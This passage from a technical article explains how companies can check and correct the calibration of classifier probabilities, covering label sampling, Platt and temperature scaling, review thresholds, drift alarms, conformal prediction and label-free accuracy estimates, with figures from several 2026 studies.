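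Jev was underconfident about the Texas crashes but overconfident on the bank messages Islam tested, so a temperature fitted to the bank messages would have made the crash probabilities worse. Islam works for Verne, a consultancy, and used a public dataset, so the bank test illustrates the method rather than a customer's experience.

Measurements from live deployments are scarce. Rafe and Das used real records but analysed them afterwards, and the trial at Box that OpenAI publicised covered 30 insurance certificates. No published study seems to track a decision model's calibration on a company's traffic for months after launch. The evidence on how long a correction lasts therefore comes from archives and public datasets.

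### Sampling and labelling

The first step is to draw a random sample of recent inputs, including those the software would handle without review. A company that keeps only its reviewers' labels will never learn how often the classifier is wrong above the threshold, because the reviewers see only the cases below it.

The sample doesn't have to match the proportions of the traffic. Suppose 70% of a company's tickets have a confidence above 0.9. A random sample of 400 would include about 280 of them, but the company may prefer to label 340 because nobody else will catch the errors in that group. It can still estimate overall accuracy by measuring accuracy separately in each group, then weighting the result for tickets above 0.9 by 0.7 and the result for the rest by 0.3. Rafe and Das also drew their sample from separate groups and weighted the results. The bank with the Portuguese messages could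 oversample them in the same way, then plot a reliability diagram for each language.

Old records sometimes already contain the labels. Levin gives the example of a support application that stores which team resolved each ticket, and advises checking that the stored label is correct and matches what the model is meant to predict. For instance, the team that closed a payout ticket may not be the one that should have received it first.

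In the Texas trial, Rafe and Das also compared Jev's answers with the fields that officers had filled in on the form. Agreement with those fields understated how faithful Jev was to the written description by a median of 0.26 on kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Officers often mention a factor in the text but leave it off the form. If a company treats such omissions as true negatives, a good classifier will look overconfident, and a correction fitted to those labels will lower probabilities that were right.

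### Fitting a correction

For a yes-or-no question, a common correction is Platt scaling on the log-odds:

logit(p′) = a × logit(p) + b

Here p is the stated probability and p′ is the corrected one. A slope a above 1 makes the probabilities more extreme, a slope below 1 makes them less extreme, and b moves them all up or down. Temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0 and a = 1/T.

Islam quotes a slope of 1.63 from the Texas study. Ignoring b, this changes a stated 0.90 to 0.97 and a stated 0.05 to 0.008. The second change probably matters more overall, because most crashes involve no seizure, and many small probabilities that are slightly too high add up to far too many predicted seizures. Jev makes this worse by rounding to two decimals, since the nearest available values for a factor that occurs in 0.2% of descriptions are 0.00 and 0.01.

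*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of other corrections in nearly 2,000 experiments, each of which paired a classifier with a dataset of images or tabular data, such as customer records. It ranked the corrections by how much each lowered the Brier score. A correction uses only the classifier's probabilities, so it cannot add resolution, and any improvement in the Brier score must come from calibration. ECE would be a worse basis for the ranking, because replacing every probability with the overall accuracy brings it close to zero.

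The table lists the best methods in each group of experiments. A method's win rate is the average share of competing methods it beat, counting the uncorrected classifier as a competitor.

| Data | Best corrections | Win rate of the best | Win rate without correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two categories, tabular, older models | Spline, quadratic, beta | about 0.6 | about 0.5 |
| Two categories, tabular, newer models | Spline, quadratic, beta | above 0.7 | below 0.5 |
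| Two categories, images | Platt scaling on log-odds | above 0.8 | below 0.2 |
| More categories, tabular, older models | Structured matrix scaling | above 0.7 | below 0.5 |
| More categories, images | Structured matrix scaling | almost 0.95 | below 0.2 |

Averaged over the three groups with two categories, Platt scaling and two close relatives, quadratic scaling and beta calibration, performed best. Structured matrix scaling lets each category's corrected score depend on the scores of the others, but limits the adjustments so that they don't follow noise. Without enough limits, this flexibility helps little. Ordinary matrix scaling fits K(K + 1) numbers for K categories (6,006 for the 77 categories of bank messages), yet it was not much better than temperature scaling, which fits one.

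Corrections that sort probabilities into groups did well on ECE but often raised the Brier score above that of the uncorrected classifier. Standard isotonic regression, which produces a stepped curve, also did much worse than a version that smooths the steps.

Berta and colleagues tested no text classifiers, and their fitting and test data came from the same source, so their ranking doesn't show which correction stays accurate longest when inputs change. For a company with a few hundred labels, Platt or temperature scaling is a sensible start. Islam found that 400 labels improved a fitted temperature hardly more than 50 did, which suggests that extra labels are better used to test the corrected scores.

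### Setting the threshold

The costs of errors and reviews determine the best threshold. Let m be the cost of a mistake, r the cost of a review and e the share of reviewed cases that the reviewer gets wrong. Acting on an answer with probability p costs (1 − p)m on average, and a review costs r + em, so the software should act when p is above

t = 1 − r/m − e

If a review takes two minutes and a mistake wastes an hour, the threshold t is 0.967 when reviewers make no errors. If reviewers send 3% of tickets to the wrong team, t falls to 0.937. Many companies will know r fairly well but have to guess m, and they can try several values of m to see how much the threshold changes.

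The formula works only if p is accurate near the threshold, which takes more labels than people tend to expect. If n labelled answers contain no errors, the 95% upper bound on the true error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The table also gives the bound for one error.

| Labelled answers above the threshold | Upper bound with no errors | Upper bound with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
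| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

Fifty answers without an error are therefore compatible with a true error rate of almost 6%. Jev's answers to the bank messages at a confidence of 1.0 were wrong 2.5% of the time, and a random sample of 50 of them would contain no errors 28% of the time. To support an error rate below 3.3%, the limit in the ticket example, a company needs 89 labelled answers above the threshold with no errors. Even if the true rate is only 1%, a sample of 89 will be free of errors 41% of the time, so the company should plan to label a few hundred answers.

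A company can't fairly test a threshold on the same labels it used to choose it, since the threshold that did best on those labels probably did so partly by luck. Husain and Saha recommend five-fold cross-validation, in which the company chooses a threshold on four-fifths of the examples, tests it on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until each fifth has been used for testing. If no threshold meets the minimum requirements, they advise reporting that instead of relaxing the requirements.

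For rare categories, accuracy is the wrong target. If 1% of crash descriptions mention a driver who fell asleep, a classifier that never flags one is 99% accurate and seems to need no review. Rafe and Das therefore set a target for precision among the flagged records and calculate how many of those a person must read to reach it. Suppose Jev flags 1,000 crashes and 150 of the flags are wrong. If people read the 300 least certain flags and these include 120 of the wrong ones, 30 errors remain among the 700 unread flags, for a precision of about 96%. Rafe and Das also check each threshold on descriptions they did not use to choose it.

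A threshold chosen on one task can wrongly reject too many cases on another. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) tested this with lists that sometimes lacked the right answer but always offered "none". The software rejected a case when the probability of "none" was above a threshold. The researchers used 80 labelled pairs to choose a threshold that rejected at most 5% of the cases whose answer was on the list, then applied each threshold to three other tasks. For both Jev and the encoder Laya, false rejections exceeded 5% in six of the twelve transfers.

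Jev's threshold for sorting encyclopaedia texts was 0.06. Applied to emotions in short posts, it caught 92% of the cases with a missing answer but also rejected 69% of those Jev could have answered. In the other direction, the emotion task's threshold was 1.00, which rejects nothing. Eighty labels from the new task often helped. On news topics, they restored detection to 82.5% with 3.3% false rejections. But on the encyclopaedia texts, even thresholds fitted to that task's own labels exceeded the 5% limit on false rejections for both models. This is unsurprising, since 4 false rejections in 80 cases are compatible with a true rate of about 11%.

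Changing the list of options can have a similar effect. When the number of intents offered rose from two to ten, Laya's false rejections rose from 15% to 49%. Jev's stayed near 3%, but the share of out-of-scope requests it caught fell from 84% to 75%. A company that adds teams to its routing list should retest its threshold.

### Testing on later data

A random split of last month's tickets shows only whether a correction works on that month's kind of ticket. To learn whether it will work next month, a company has to fit it on older data and test it on newer data. In *Beyond Ranking*, Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this for search results. They fitted Platt scaling to 2,257 human judgments from 2019 of whether a passage answered a query, then tested it on 2,786 judgments from 2021, with new queries and a new collection of passages.

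Before the correction, only 66% of the passages that Jev scored above 0.9 were relevant. It gave 1,006 passages a score of exactly 0 or 1 and was wrong on 158 of them. Zhuang and colleagues moved these scores by a millionth, which allows the correction to change them. The table also gives the average over four collections from other domains, such as news and research on COVID-19.

| Jev's probabilities | Brier score, before → after | ECE, before → after | Log loss, before → after |
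|---|---|---|---|
| New year and collection | 0.213 → 0.147 | 0.211 → 0.100 | 1.315 → 0.478 |
| Other domains | 0.197 → 0.214 | 0.175 → 0.206 | 1.044 → 0.654 |

The correction removed about half of the ECE two years later, but in the other domains it made both the Brier score and ECE worse on average. Log loss improved in both settings, probably because the correction made confident wrong predictions less extreme, and log loss penalizes those most. The labelling rule may explain part of the failure. In the other domains, a passage counted as relevant at a lower grade than in the 2019 judgments, so a correction that lowered Jev's probabilities could easily lower them too far.

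Correcting the probabilities helped less in practice than the change in ECE suggests. When Zhuang and colleagues used the probabilities to decide how many results to return for each query, the correction raised F1 from 0.618 to 0.638, close to the 0.630 from a threshold tuned on the 2019 labels. Always returning ten results scored 0.506, so most of the gain over a fixed list came from using Jev's probabilities, even uncorrected.

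The uncorrected Brier score ranged from 0.196 to 0.322 across different wordings of the question, but after a separate correction for each wording, all the scores were within 0.01 of one another. The wording therefore hardly matters as long as the company fits a new correction whenever it changes the question.

After launch, the company needs to keep labelling some of the cases that nobody reviews. Suppose it labels 100 a month, the classifier normally gets 2% wrong, and six or more errors trigger an alarm. False alarms will occur in 1.5% of months. If the error rate rises to 5%, the chance of an alarm is only 38% a month, so the company will take two to three months on average to notice. Pooling three months of labels and setting the alarm at 12 errors catches the same rise about 80% of the time. Small changes take a long time to detect with any number of labels the company can afford, so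 it should also watch for sudden changes in the mix of inputs, the share of high-confidence predictions and the number of complaints.

If the labels show that only the base rate has changed, correcting the log-odds for the new rate is enough. Otherwise the company has to fit a new correction. No correction will help if the classifier no longer ranks right answers above wrong ones.

### Conformal prediction

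Conformal prediction offers a guarantee about lists of answers. In its simplest form, a company takes n labelled cases and, for each, computes 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer. It sorts these numbers from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the share of lists it will allow to miss the right answer. With 99 cases and an α of 0.1, this is the 90th number. If that number is 0.70, the list for a new case includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.30. The ticket with probabilities of 0.54, 0.33, 0.09 and 0.04 would get a list of two teams, billing and technical, and the software could pass it to a person because the list has more than one entry.

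The list contains the right answer at least 90% of the time, however poor the classifier is, though a poor classifier produces longer lists. The guarantee requires the labelled and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as with random draws from the same traffic. The 90% is also only an average, so the lists could contain the right answer for all of the 90% of cases that resemble the training data and for none of the other 10%.

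In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) try to improve coverage where the classifier is unreliable. They split a small set of recent labelled cases in half. They train an audit model on the first half to predict whether the classifier's answer is right. This model can use the input itself, the classifier's confidence or the input's distance from the training data. They use the second half to compute the conformal cut-off, either from probabilities that the audit model has adjusted or separately for cases it marks as reliable and unreliable.

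The shift is "unknown" in that nobody has to describe how the recent cases differ from the training data. The recent labels must still come from the same population as the cases the company applies the method to.

The version with separate cut-offs guarantees 90% coverage within the groups that the audit model forms. For the groups that are truly reliable and unreliable, the guarantee weakens with the audit model's mistakes:

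coverage ≥ 1 − α − (1 + α) × (share of cases in the wrong group) / (share of cases in the true group)

Suppose 10% of cases are truly unreliable and the audit model puts 2% of all cases in the wrong group. With an α of 0.1, the guaranteed coverage for the unreliable cases is 0.9 − 1.1 × 0.02 / 0.10, or 68%. With 5% in the wrong group, it falls to 35%. Actual coverage may be much higher, but the guarantee for a small group is weak unless the audit model is very accurate.

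Zhou and colleagues tested the method on tissue images, 90% from the hospital where the classifier had trained and 10% from another. With 200 to 2,000 labelled images, every method reached 90% coverage overall. Ordinary conformal prediction fell below that on images where the classifier was unreliable, even after temperature scaling. The audited versions included the correct label for more of these images without making the lists of possible labels much longer. Retraining the classifier on the new labels produced overly long lists, and their length did not indicate which images were hard. With very few labels, however, the audit model may learn too little, and splitting the labels leaves even fewer for setting the cut-off.

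### Confidence and distance

Distance from familiar examples could serve as a warning signal, because softmax confidence doesn't measure it. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) compared distance and softmax confidence on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The distance score measured how far an image's internal representation was from the average for its predicted category. For each score, Gogulapati looked for a threshold certified, with 95% confidence, to keep the error rate among accepted answers at or below 5%. The table gives each score's AUROC for detecting errors and the share of test images accepted at the certified threshold.

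| Score | AUROC | 250 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.923 | 71% | 80% | 85% |
| Distance | 0.822 | none certified | none certified | 62% |
| Confidence, entropy and distance | 0.881 | none certified | 68% | 81% |

Entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the categories, did about as well on its own as confidence. Adding distance made the combined score worse, especially among the most trusted answers. The most trusted half of the 10,000 test images contained 8 errors when the images were ranked by confidence, 34 when ranked by the combined score and 48 when ranked by distance alone.

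The certificates were strict because they had to hold for 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size at once. Certifying a 5% limit takes 59 accepted answers without an error for one threshold chosen in advance, but 171 for all 315 combinations. A company with few labels should therefore test only a few thresholds. The strictness also kept errors well under the limit. With 1,000 labels, about 2% of the answers accepted by confidence were wrong in the test.

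Gogulapati tested one simple distance measure on one network, with no changed images, so the results don't show whether distance helps on unfamiliar inputs. In Su and colleagues' experiments with new subtypes, a distance measure did slightly worse than chance. Neither study rules out a better measure, but a company should test one on its own unfamiliar cases before relying on it.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

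Some methods try to estimate accuracy on new inputs from model outputs, without labels for those inputs. One of the simplest, average thresholded confidence, starts with labelled familiar inputs. If the classifier is right on 90% of these, the method finds the confidence level that 90% of its answers exceed. If only 80% of the answers to new inputs exceed that level, the estimated accuracy is 80%. Another method uses how often several models agree.

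In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they compared the models' ranking by estimated accuracy with their ranking by actual accuracy. The rank correlations in the table can range from 1 (same order) to −1 (reverse order).

| Dataset and change | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
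| CIFAR-10-C, damaged photographs | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 of 10 |
| Amazon, reviews by other people | 0.75 | 0.81 | 3 of 9 |
| CivilComments, online comments mentioning different groups | 0.81 | 0.82 | 3 of 9 |
| Camelyon17, tissue images from other hospitals | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 of 10 |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays of ill women | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 of 10 |

Nearly all of the ten methods worked on damaged versions of the small CIFAR photographs, but only four worked on damaged ImageNet photographs. Many natural changes were also difficult, and the methods did worst when the new data came from a group for which the models had learned a misleading shortcut. In one dataset of faces, most blond people were women, so models classified blond men as not blond with high confidence. Accuracy estimates based on that confidence are therefore too high for blond men. Thresholded confidence and agreement did better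 on the two text datasets, but two datasets are too few to show that these methods work on text in general.

A method with a high rank correlation can still give inaccurate estimates. It could rank 30 models perfectly while overstating the accuracy of each by 20 points. For a company with a single classifier, a sudden drop in estimated accuracy is a good reason to label more cases, but a steady estimate is weak reassurance. When Portuguese messages became more common at the bank, the classifier's accuracy fell but its confidence stayed the same, so any method that uses only confidence would have shown no change.

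None of these methods can certify a classifier on inputs that are missing from the labels and fall outside the method's assumptions. Suppose a company's labels support the claim that at most 5% of its classifier's unreviewed answers are wrong. The company then launches a product, and a tenth of the unreviewed tickets are now about that product. Even if the claim still holds for the other tickets, the overall error rate could be as high as 0.9 × 5% + 10%, or 14.5%, because without labels for the new tickets, the company can't rule out that the classifier gets them all wrong. It can estimate the error rate more precisely by labelling some of the new tickets, and until it has enough labels, it can send every ticket that names the product to a person.
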